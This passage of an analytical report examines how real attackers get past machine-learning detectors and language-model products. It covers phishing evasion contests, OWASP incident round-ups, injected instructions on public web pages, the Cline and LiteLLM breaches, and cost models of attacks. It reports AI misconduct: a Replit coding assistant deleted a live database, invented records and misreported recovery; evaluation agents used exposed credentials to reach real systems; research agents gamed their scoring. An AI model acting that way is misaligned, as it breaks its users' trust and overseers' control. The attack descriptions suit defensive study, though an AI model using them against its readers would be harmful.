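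The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious in the second layer may face a lower posting limit in the third. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer triggered the block. Facebook may respond by banning the account, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting, and the same image may get different responses at different times.

A spammer who computed an image that perfectly fooled the last layer would still need convincing accounts and have to post slowly enough to look human. Slow posting is a serious handicap because very few people buy from any one advertisement, so spammers rely on volume. A reviewer of the paper objected that a patient spammer might behave much like an ordinary user. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that such spammers are harder to catch, but expected them to be rare because the effort would rarely be worthwhile.

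This account explains why fooling one classifier may achieve little. It omits how many attacks each layer stopped and how the attackers built them, so it isn't a record of what spammers tried. The first three layers would also be less likely to stop an attacker trying to get a single image to a single person.

### Evasion contests

Contests show how skilled people attack a detector when they are free to choose their methods. In August and September 2021, the security company CUJO AI ran one in which contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Unlike the commercial detector, these detectors read a page's code, not its image. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), each page that got past a detector earned one point, and ties went to the team that sent the detectors the fewest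 queries.

Four of the nine entrants scored the maximum of 70 points. Checking all ten pages against all seven detectors took 70 queries, so the best teams had very few chances to experiment.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

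Ryan Reeves, who worked alone and came third, tried the home pages of popular websites until one, Adobe's, passed all seven detectors. Reeves then encoded the phishing page as a string of characters, hid the string inside Adobe's code and added a short script that rebuilt the phishing page in the visitor's browser. The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, also encoded the page but mixed the string with verses from the Bible so that its letters would look more like natural writing.

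Both attacks were handcrafted, but neither was simple, because they relied on knowledge of how web pages work. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries and a few days of intense effort, even though they knew something about the detectors' internals. Making more queries did not make up for a lack of skill, as the team in last place made more than 110,000 and scored three points.

Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to show that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The winning team needed about half as many queries as Reeves, but two people took up to 42 days, compared with 12 days for Reeves. These are calendar days, and nobody recorded the hours worked. The fourth team's queries probably came from a program that needed little human attention.

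The contest is weaker evidence that skilled attackers prefer to avoid gradients, because its rules discouraged the obvious way of using them. Kaspersky's team said it first considered training a substitute model on the detectors' answers, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea after seeing that the leader had needed only 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the timing, since that score appeared the day before the contest closed and Kaspersky had made its first submission ten days earlier. They agree that the public leaderboard influenced the teams, and think that without it the winners might have trained the substitute.

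A 2020 malware contest had a similar result. Contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past a set of detectors while keeping the programs working. The designers of the detector that won the defensive round had prepared for attackers who would probe it, and it stopped 77% of the malware submitted against it. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one inside another program, and they said that known, simple techniques had been enough.

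Criminals have used a trick similar to the Bible verses. OECD's *Conversation Overflow Attacks Exploit AI Email Security to Enable Phishing* (2024), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes phishing emails containing hidden, harmless text. The text misled AI-based filters, and the attackers then stole passwords and company data. The entry's summary is brief and AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of how well the trick worked. But it does report real attackers getting past a machine-learning filter with a method that required no access to the model.

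### What researchers and practitioners were studying

Attackers may mostly use simple tactics, but academic research has concentrated on other problems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 64 that focused on attacking machine-learning models and 24 on defending them. Of these 88 papers, 63% used images, and only 5% studied malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are active every day. About 80% tested a single model without reproducing the software around it.

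Only a fifth of the papers experimented on systems or models in real use. None of those systems was hidden from its users the way Facebook's spam filter or the commercial phishing detector is. Researchers had some good reasons for this, since companies seldom let outsiders test such products and a realistic imitation is hard to build. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be sound and that the problem is the overall pattern.

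The review covers published research, so it can't show what attackers do. It also doesn't count how many of the 88 papers used gradients. The 12 questions asked about each paper covered topics such as its type of data, its treatment of cost and the attacker's knowledge, but not how the attack worked out what to change. The review supports the complaint that research neglects whole systems much better than it supports the title's contrast between researchers who use gradients and attackers who don't.

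People who build these systems were not very worried. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies by Kumar and colleagues. Most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning and were mainly concerned about poisoned training data. When Grosse and colleagues later asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, the general reaction was "Why do so?" The research firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that by 2022 nearly a third of cyberattacks would involve poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The handful of results from the incident database does not suggest attacks on that scale.

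Practitioners' lack of concern is only indirect evidence, since many of them hadn't thought about the problem, though some had. In July 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued on Twitter that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that the attacks were never meant to beat a complete commercial product and that they exposed real weaknesses in some designs.

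Apruzzese and colleagues think companies and researchers were both right, because they had different attackers in mind. Companies give priority to attacks that hit many customers at once, while researchers often imagine a subtle attacker with a particular target. That kind of attacker is also more likely to find a computed attack worth the effort.

### From phishing detectors to language models

The study by Apruzzese and colleagues has become a standard reference for claims about language-model products, although they didn't examine any. They collected their data in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and none of their case studies involves anyone writing prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit the study with the observation that real attackers don't compute gradients, "they prompt engineer", but the second half of that line does not appear in it. The Decoder's *Microsoft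 tested 100 AI tools and found hackers don't need complex math* also attributes a version of the line to the study.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that the phishing pages "successfully evaded" the detector, whereas the original paper says the detector could not classify them with confidence. The new wording makes simple tactics sound more effective than the data can show.

The analogy with language models is still reasonable, since phishers seem to use whatever is easy and works well enough, and writing a prompt is even easier. But the phishers couldn't see the detector they were attacking and got hardly any feedback, which may partly explain why they kept to simple methods. People who attack a public chatbot or a product built on an open model don't face the same obstacle.

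## What the record of actual breaches shows

Few breaches of products built on language models are on record, though they would be a better guide to those products' attackers than phishing pages are. Fabian and Rosenblatt were still noting this rarity in March 2026, and it is one reason Google depends so much on its AI red team. Defenders of AI products lack the long history of breaches that defenders of ordinary computer systems can study, so they mostly have to rehearse attacks that haven't happened yet.

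A small record of breaches can't show which attacks are most common. Suppose investigators knew exactly how the attackers got in for 20 breaches picked at random, and none involved a gradient-based attack. Such attacks could still make up as much as 14% of all breaches, because a sample of 20 would miss them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The public collections are much weaker evidence than this, since their compilers don't pick cases at random and often don't know the attacker's exact method.

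### OWASP's quarterly round-ups

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes round-ups of recent attacks and failures involving generative AI. The *GenAI Exploit Round-up Report Q1 2026* (OWASP, 2026) covers January 1 to April 11 and is not meant to be exhaustive. OWASP (2025) said the cases in its round-up for the second quarter of 2025 came from online sources and reader submissions, and included both documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities. That edition listed a jailbreak of GPT-4.1 alongside a deepfake voice scam aimed at banks, which may not have involved breaking an AI product.

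The first-quarter report for 2026 lists eight cases, according to a summary by the news site Claw Times. They are very different kinds of events.

| Case | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM and Mercor | A backdoor in a widely used software package affected AI labs | Real attack on an AI component |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code on a tool for building AI applications | Real attack on an AI product |
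| Mexican government | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools to break into government agencies | Real attack, with AI as the tool |
| Claude Code | Source code leaked, and criminals used the leak as bait for malware | Leak, then ordinary malware |
| Meta | An internal agent exposed data through a privilege or configuration failure | Internal failure |
| OpenClaw | A personal agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox | Accident |
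| Vertex AI | Researchers abused an agent's excessive privileges on Google's cloud platform | Demonstration |
| GrafanaGhost | Researchers found that planted instructions could leak data from a monitoring tool | Demonstration |

Outsiders clearly attacked an AI product or one of its components in only two of the eight cases, LiteLLM and Flowise, and both times they got in through conventional weaknesses. GrafanaGhost, the one case that plainly depended on prompt injection, was a demonstration. These cases give little support to the idea that criminals are already breaking products with handwritten prompts. They are consistent with the findings of red teams, who also find plenty of conventional bugs.

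OWASP classifies each case using two of its lists of risks, one for LLM applications and one for agents. The labels are broad enough to group events that have little in common. The Mexican breach, which exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data, appears under "excessive agency", a label that normally means a product can do more than it should. But in this case the attackers were using the AI, not the victims. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* counts this breach among the report's most significant cases. Although the breach is serious, it is evidence of what criminals do with AI products, not of how they break them.

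The later round-ups have the same limits. OWASP describes the second-quarter edition as six selected cases, drawn from incidents and technical disclosures, and the third-quarter edition as another selection. The first two editions also overlap by 11 days, so adding them together could count a case twice. A selection of six or eight striking cases can show a developer what can go wrong, but not how often, because an editor has little reason to include the tenth leak of the same kind.

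According to Claw Times, the first-quarter report describes a "clear transition from theoretical risks to real-world exploitation". The Flowise and LiteLLM cases show that attackers now target the software around models, but two cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the faults involved were familiar long before language models.

### OWASP's report on agents

Version 2.01 of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, from mid-2026, links nearly every type of risk to a CVE entry, a vendor's advisory or a report of a breach, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The previous year's edition mostly catalogued plausible threats.

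The report's figures mainly cover software projects and security advisories. OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, of which 28 were coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. These are not counts of breaches, because an advisory announces a flaw, usually with a fix, and needn't mean that anyone has attacked it. A project with many users and a careful security team may also publish more advisories than a more dangerous project that nobody has examined.

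Help Net Security picks out six cases from the report. Three are disclosed vulnerabilities: one in software that connects agents to tools, one in the code editor Cursor and one in OpenAI's Codex. Two are real attacks that used malicious software packages. In the sixth, a 2025 accident at the software company Replit, a coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing. The assistant then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. OWASP includes the accident because an attacker could have used the same excessive permissions. Although that is a fair reason to fix the permissions, it doesn't justify counting the accident as an attack.

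OWASP judged that prompt injection can contribute to six of the ten risks on its list for agents, but this doesn't show how often attackers have used it. In both of the real attacks, the attackers put malicious code into a package that developers already trusted, so they didn't have to manipulate a model.

### The 2026 Top 10 and its incident data

OWASP's best-known publication on language models ranks the ten most critical risks. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP also checked the practitioners' vote against incident records. OWASP (2026) describes the result as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

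ReversingLabs, a software security company, explains where the records came from. The project collected 7,714 from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. About 86% of the records, or 6,639, had enough detail to sort. The final ranking combined the two sources as

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident data.

The project's leaders gave the data a small weight so that one unusual year couldn't override the practitioners.

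Prompt injection came first in both the vote and OWASP's final list, but it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a "defense effect", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the list.

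That may be part of the answer, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if many had succeeded without anyone noticing. OWASP's explanation is also hard to reconcile with what Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs, which is that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. People broke all 13 leading models in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so defences in the model would probably not have stopped criminals who tried as hard as the contestants did.

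A fourth explanation is that vulnerability databases record flaws in software. If everyone followed NVIDIA's rule of blaming the application instead of the model, a successful injection would often appear as a data leak or an unsafe use of code, and a classifier could easily label it as one of those. These databases also typically give a flaw one entry however often attackers use it, so even a perfect classifier would count kinds of flaw instead of attacks.

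Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom in the vote, but it ranked near the top in the records, the widest gap on the list. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer can do a lot of damage, particularly if an agent acts on it, but usually no attacker is involved, so the category's high rank shows that the records mix attacks with accidents. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti says how many of the 7,714 records were breaches, accidents or researchers' findings. Without that breakdown, the data can't confirm or refute the red teams' view of what attackers do.

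The vote and the data matched most closely on the disclosure of sensitive information, which came second. Both also supported moving excessive agency from sixth place to third, as more companies let models send emails, change files and use cloud services. This fits the red teams' view that products are more dangerous when a model can act. But much of the disclosure category consists of people accidentally giving confidential data to a model that later repeats it, so here too the match shows what goes wrong, not how attackers work.

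*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of roughly the same size, defines "incident" broadly. It had 7,725 entries in June 2026, according to its release notice. An entry can be a real breach, a disclosed vulnerability, an attack that a researcher has demonstrated, or a red-team finding with enough detail to repeat. The dataset even has one entry for each test in garak, NVIDIA's tool for scanning language models for weaknesses. It labels each entry by type, so a careful user can pick out the real-world cases, but the total largely counts what could happen.

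### Prompt injections on public web pages

Google has looked for attacks directly instead of waiting for reports. *AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, April 2026) describes a search of the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems. The researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion web pages, and narrowed down the pages in stages.

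1. **Pattern matching.** Software looked for well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI" or an order to ignore earlier instructions.
2. **Classification by a model.** Gemini judged what the suspicious text was for, and whether it belonged on the page or seemed out of place.
3. **Human review.** People checked the results.

The later stages were necessary because most of the matches were harmless. A simple search finds far more examples quoted in articles about prompt injection than real attempts.

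Many of the real attempts were also harmless. One page had invisible text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some website authors told assistants what to include in a summary, and some businesses told them to recommend the business over its competitors. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never stopped loading. The promotional prompts were the most professional, and at least one seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

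A small number of injections were attempts to steal data, and others were commands for an assistant to delete every file on the user's machine. The researchers thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and the theft attempts were even less sophisticated. One of the theft attempts was clearly the site owner's own experiment. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them on a large scale.

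Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple the number in a year if it continued. Google doesn't give the number of pages, however, so the total could still be only a few dozen. The researchers expect the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attacks are getting cheaper.

This is the best direct evidence on whether real injections are crude, and it supports the view that most are. But the method favours crude injections because it searches for well-known phrases, which people who write crude injections tend to copy. The email in the EchoLeak attack read like an ordinary request to a colleague, and the first stage of the search might well have missed similar text on a web page. It would probably also miss a suffix computed with GCG, which is gibberish and contains none of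 the phrases. The study therefore can't show that gradient-based injections are absent from the web.

It also measures attempts, and can't show whether any AI system read the pages and obeyed them. The archive leaves out private emails, shared documents, any site that requires a login, and most social media. Someone who wants a particular company's secrets has good reason to use email or shared documents, because a planted instruction there reaches the right assistant and outsiders can't see it. Security companies have found injections on live sites too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint published its own evidence in the same week as Google. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, covers the same kind of attack.

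### Four documented cases

Individual cases give a better idea of how products fail, even if they can't show how often.

**Chat & Ask AI, 2026.** This chatbot app has more than 50 million users. The round-up Last Week in AI reported that an independent security researcher found 300 million of their messages accessible to outsiders. The news site 404 Media traced the exposure to a misconfiguration of Firebase, a Google service that many apps use to store data. The app's language model played no part. The potential harm was very large because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. No public evidence shows that a criminal reached the messages before the researcher did, so theft is unconfirmed.

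The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. Its developer released 15 clean versions, which built up trust, and then in 2025 added a single line that secretly sent data out. Help Net Security calls it the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in real use. The attack was technically trivial but took patience. The agents worked as intended, and the model could not see what the package did with each email.

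**Cline, February 2026.** The attack on Cline, a popular coding agent, is one of the clearest known cases of real attackers using prompt injection. Cline used a model to sort bug reports on its public GitHub page, where anyone could file one. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could make the model install an attacker's code, which could then gain access to the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. About a week after Khan published this, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was small, but the attacker could have installed anything. Khan concluded that someone had found Khan's test of the method and used it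 against Cline.

The attack started with a sentence or two of plain English, but it would have achieved little without conventional security faults. A model that reads messages from strangers had permission to run commands, and from there an attacker could reach the publishing credentials. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's red teams describe a very similar pattern.

In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many AI products use to send requests to different models. They first compromised the automated build process of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, and through it obtained the credential for publishing LiteLLM. The two versions they released with the backdoor were available for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems often download the same package many times. Mercor, a company that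 supplies training data to AI labs, was among those affected.

Help Net Security attributes the attack to an autonomous program called hackerbot-claw. Other security companies have attributed the LiteLLM releases to a criminal group called TeamPCP, so the program's role is uncertain. In either case, the attackers wanted credentials, and AI companies were a good place to find them. A month later, three releases of Xinference, a package for running models on a company's own machines, carried code that stole cloud credentials and passwords as soon as a program loaded the package. *awesome ai agent attacks*, a public list, puts Xinference's total downloads at more than 600,000.

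None of the four breaches required computing a gradient, and only Cline's required fooling a model. The breaches match the red teams' findings on conventional bugs quite well. The biggest difference is the number of attacks on suppliers. NVIDIA's team has tested malicious packages, but its lists of the most important faults cover the product itself, whereas the LiteLLM attackers never touched their victims' products directly.

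The rules that red teams work under explain some of this difference. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's team may attack only systems that its parent company Alphabet fully owns and manages, and it may not bribe or threaten anyone. It therefore could not have broken into another company's security scanner, whereas real attackers can start with whichever supplier is weakest. A red team's report is likely to understate this route even if the team is skilled.

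### Biases in the record

The record overrepresents the attacks that are easiest to find. The malicious code in LiteLLM, postmark-mcp and Xinference was in public package stores, where any researcher could download and study it. An injection in a private email leaves evidence only in one company's mailbox and logs, and an attack like Shadowleak may leave little even there. Skilled attackers also try to avoid notice, so the record probably makes attackers look less capable than they are, though it is impossible to tell from the record by how much.

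Companies often don't know which AI products their staff are using. Help Net Security cites an IBM figure that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools adopted without approval. A company can't report a breach of a tool it doesn't know about. When it does find a breach, it may disclose the loss but not the method, because of embarrassment, legal advice or a wish not to help other attackers.

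New laws may reveal more cases. European rules require financial firms to notify regulators of a major incident within four hours, and companies in other important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will give developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, while California allows 15 days. However, these reports go to governments, and much of what regulators learn may never reach a public database.

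Security vendors compile or pay for much of the public record. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI, in the same press release as the 2026 Top 10. Zenity sells protection for agents, and its *Inside the OWASP State of Agentic Security & Governance* advertises a discussion between the report's authors and potential customers. Many entries in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* come from vendors' blogs. Vendors have an incentive to publicise new and alarming attacks, and much less reason to write about a database that someone left unsecured.

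This bias should make prompt injection look more common than it is. OWASP's finding that prompt injection would miss the top ten on incident data alone is more believable because it goes against the interest of many of OWASP's supporters. Vendors would have the same incentive to publicise gradient-based attacks, since catching a criminal using one would make an excellent story. The lack of such stories is modest evidence that these attacks are rare, although vendors can publicise only the attacks they recognise.

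Even a complete list of breaches wouldn't settle the argument about gradients if it used today's categories. "Prompt injection" describes where the malicious text went and what it did, but not whether a person wrote it, a model found it after hundreds of attempts, or a program computed it from a gradient. As with the phishing pages, the finished text often doesn't show which. Each entry in *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has fields for the type of attack, the product affected and the severity, among others, but none for how the attacker produced the input.

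## Why attackers choose cheap methods, and whether AI agents change that

Most of the documented breaches began with a stolen credential, a bad configuration or a doctored package, and blurred logos seem to have been enough for the phishers of 2022. Attackers probably chose these methods because they were cheap. People can still disagree about whether attackers will keep choosing them, because AI agents are making some kinds of attack much cheaper.

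### The average cost of a success

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p. An attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so the average cost of a success is

c / p.

A rational attacker picks the available method with the lowest cost and goes ahead if that cost is less than the value of the prize. The cost should include the attacker's own time, which researchers tend to leave out. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted only expenses. None of the 88 measured human effort.

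The figures in this example are invented.

| Method | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted prompts | $2 | 5% | $40 |
| Conventional bug | $1,500 | 50% | $3,000 |
| Gradient-based attack | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |

Making the gradient-based attack ten times more expensive, at $50,000 per success, does not deter attackers, because they can still use prompts for $40. Blocking prompt attacks completely raises the attacker's cost to $3,000, the cost of exploiting the conventional bug. Attackers will then give up if the prize is worth $1,000, but will exploit the bug if it is worth $10,000.

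Partly blocking the cheapest method of attack can still leave it the cheapest. A filter that stops nine out of ten prompts that would otherwise succeed cuts the success rate to 0.5%. At $2 per attempt, each success would cost $400, and prompts would still be the cheapest method by far. The bug would become cheaper only if fewer than one prompt in 1,500 worked.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But a trick that a product always blocks will fail however often the attacker repeats it, and a skilled attacker learns from failures and does better over time. Attackers also have to guess p. Some don't seek profit, such as a spy who needs one particular company's secrets and can't switch to an easier victim.

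Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They write that jailbreaking most models currently costs little, which is why real attackers usually don't use expensive attacks. They also cite a theoretical result that for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. Safety training can therefore make jailbreaks more expensive but can't rule them out, so the practical aim is to raise the cost well above what the attacker could gain.

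They give no prices, so this explanation is plausible but not measured. It also implies that the present pattern is temporary if defenses improve. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that developers will largely bring prompt injections under control, as they have with buffer overflows, an old flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. If so, prompts will stop being cheap, and attackers will turn to the next cheapest method, which in the invented example is still not the gradient-based attack.

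### When the expensive attack becomes the cheap one

The table charges the attacker the full price for every success, but some attacks have to be paid for only once. Suppose the $5,000 buys a string of tokens that works against every customer of the same product at negligible extra cost. Against n targets, the string still costs $5,000, while prompts cost $40 × n. The costs are equal when

n = 5,000 / 40 = 125,

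so the gradient-based attack is cheaper for anyone with more than 125 targets.

This assumes that the attacker has to find a new prompt for each target. If a good handwritten prompt also works everywhere, the attacker pays $40 once and the computed string never becomes cheaper. The evidence so far suggests that handwritten text is at least as reusable as computed strings. More than a fifth of the LLMail-Inject emails that researchers replayed on GPT-5 still worked, whereas hardly any of the injections that Hofer and colleagues computed on a small model did. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough.

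Conventional bugs can be reused too. In the example, a reusable bug costs $3,000 and becomes more economical than prompts after only 75 targets. The attackers who put a backdoor in LiteLLM used this advantage. They did the hard part once, at a supplier's supplier, and then waited for AI companies to download the compromised software.

One of three limits on reuse is transfer, or whether a string computed for one target works on others. If it works on only one target in ten, the attacker has to try it on more than 1,250 to come out ahead. Transfer matters much less when thousands of customers use the same model in the same product. Gmail's file-type detector, whose weights were published, was close to an ideal target.

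An attack works only until the developer patches the flaw. An attacker who can reach five targets a day needs more than 25 days to recover $5,000. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, which would have been long enough, but Superhuman disabled its vulnerable features over a weekend. Researchers had reported both flaws. When a criminal finds a flaw, the developer has no reason to start fixing it until somebody notices the attack.

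That makes detection important, and each use gives someone another chance to notice the attack. If one use in 100 exposes it, the attack lasts 100 uses on average, too few to recover its cost in this example. The attacker can use it less often to keep it secret, but then the cost is spread over fewer victims. Expensive reusable attacks therefore make most sense for attackers who can hit a great many targets at once, or who have a few targets so valuable that $5,000 hardly matters.

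### What attackers have done with AI agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model look for weaknesses in a target and try to exploit them. Developers originally built these tools for red teams. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers combine them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

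The AI-driven attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, but the NCSC said that none was novel, as they exploited known weaknesses that organisations should already have fixed. In the NCSC's view, the frameworks add speed and thoroughness. They search everything, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

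Attackers may now need little skill. In one case Johnson describes, someone chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without suggesting which services to attack or how to research them. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said attackers often use older models because the safeguards on these models are easy to get past, and start a new session if the model refuses.

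In these attacks, the attackers used AI as a tool against organisations of all kinds, so they aren't direct evidence of how criminals break AI products. But the software around a model has the same ordinary faults as other software. Mandiant's testers, for example, used SQL injection to take over the database behind a banking chatbot. An agent that scans all of a company's internet-facing systems will find a faulty AI product along with the other faulty systems.

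AI agents have also used simple methods to break into systems, without being told to act as criminals. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic methods, including reusing exposed credentials. An agent under pressure to finish a task has much the same reason as a criminal to try an exposed password before a more sophisticated attack.

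The current frameworks do have a weakness, which is that their activity is noisy and easy to detect. This could matter a lot for cost. Suppose a defender catches an attacker on a fraction d of attempts, and getting caught costs the attacker an amount K in lost accounts and servers. A success then costs

(c + d × K) / p

on average. With invented values of 10% for d and $1,000 for K, the price of a success with $2 prompts rises from $40 to $2,040. The price with the conventional bug rises only from $3,000 to $3,200, because it involves far fewer failures. Noise therefore hurts exactly the methods that rely on trying again and again. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, and an attacker who rents servers under false names may not lose anything like $1,000.

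It is also unclear how much the total number of attacks has grown. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November officials still said they had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC warned about AI-assisted attacks but gave no numbers. By December, some security companies were turning away clients because they couldn't keep up, and they blamed AI for the extra work, though Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, notes that not all companies agree.

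### What agents pay to find a flaw

In a December 2025 study, Anthropic tested in simulation whether AI agents could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. According to CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security*, GPT-5 examined 2,849 contracts for about $3,476 and found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated thefts.

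In the formula, c was $1.22 and p was 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%. Each success therefore cost $1,738 and brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. That margin is so thin that the agent would probably have lost money if it had missed either flaw. But if the price of running the model halved, the profit per flaw would rise to nearly $1,000. CryptoSlate also calls the cost an upper bound. A fall in the price of computing can thus make a marginal crime much more profitable, even if the agents don't improve.

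Other published cases give a price for one success without saying how many attempts failed, so they show c but not p. In one such case, in April 2026, Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a working exploit against the outdated version of Google's Chrome browser inside the chat app Discord. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* reports that, on top of the $2,283 for the model, the work took about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, spent getting the model out of dead ends, for a total cost of about $6,283. Nearly two-thirds of that was human labour. Google offers $10,000 for exploits of this sort, so a legal reward could have covered the cost.

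Three months later, the human share of the work had shrunk. Pedhapati describes in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built an exploit for a recent version of Chrome with only limited nudges. Only experts and people who can hire them can carry out an attack that needs 20 hours of expert work, but many more people can attempt one that needs just an occasional nudge.

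The security company Searchlight Cyber spent even less to exploit a flaw in WordPress, the website software. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the same model found an SQL injection and used it to take complete control of the server for about $25. The prompt was adapted from one that OpenAI had published for solving a mathematics problem.

If a conventional bug cost $25 instead of the invented $1,500, and the chance of success stayed at 50%, a success would cost $50, compared with $40 for prompts. Blocking prompts would then add only $10 to the attacker's cost, instead of $2,960. The $25 excludes salaries and any failed runs, so the true cost is higher, but the example shows how agents could make the costs of using bugs and prompts much closer than they have been.

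### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, showed that AI can help find serious flaws in widely shared software. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The security company Calif had found the first in August, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently a few weeks later using models from both companies.

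Two teams found the PHP flaws within weeks, which is worrying because criminals might have found them next. A flaw this widespread is also an extreme case of reuse, because an attacker can try the same attack on millions of possible targets. The attacker could spend far more than $5,000 finding the flaw and still pay almost nothing per victim. An AI product whose website ran on PHP was exposed like any other PHP site, whatever model it used.

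The companies disagree about how much the models contributed to the discovery. OpenAI presented it as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif said that it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). By Calif's account, the audit still depended on scarce expertise, which simple estimates of computing cost leave out.

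One of the flaws dated back to a 2024 security audit, and PHP's developers had repeatedly started and stopped work on a fix. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains that the developers disagreed about how to repair it without breaking other software, and knew of no way to use it to run code. The flaw drew serious attention only after the AI-assisted review. Many organisations have known faults that nobody has fixed because nobody has shown they are dangerous. Agents make it easier for both attackers and defenders to show that.

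### Whether agents make computed attacks cheap

Agents can also research attacks on models. The clearest evidence is *Claudini*, in which agents improved gradient-based algorithms by repeatedly rewriting an algorithm, measuring its performance and using the results to choose the next change. The algorithms that beat Meta-SecAlign came from work on a few small, unrelated models.

The agents made progress mainly by combining and tuning already published ideas. They did much worse when they started without a library of earlier attacks, and some gamed the scoring instead of improving the attack. *Claudini* treats these results as a minimum for what research agents can do, since its setup gave them little chance to explore half-finished ideas. Its main text gives no cost in dollars, so it can't show how cheap such research has become.

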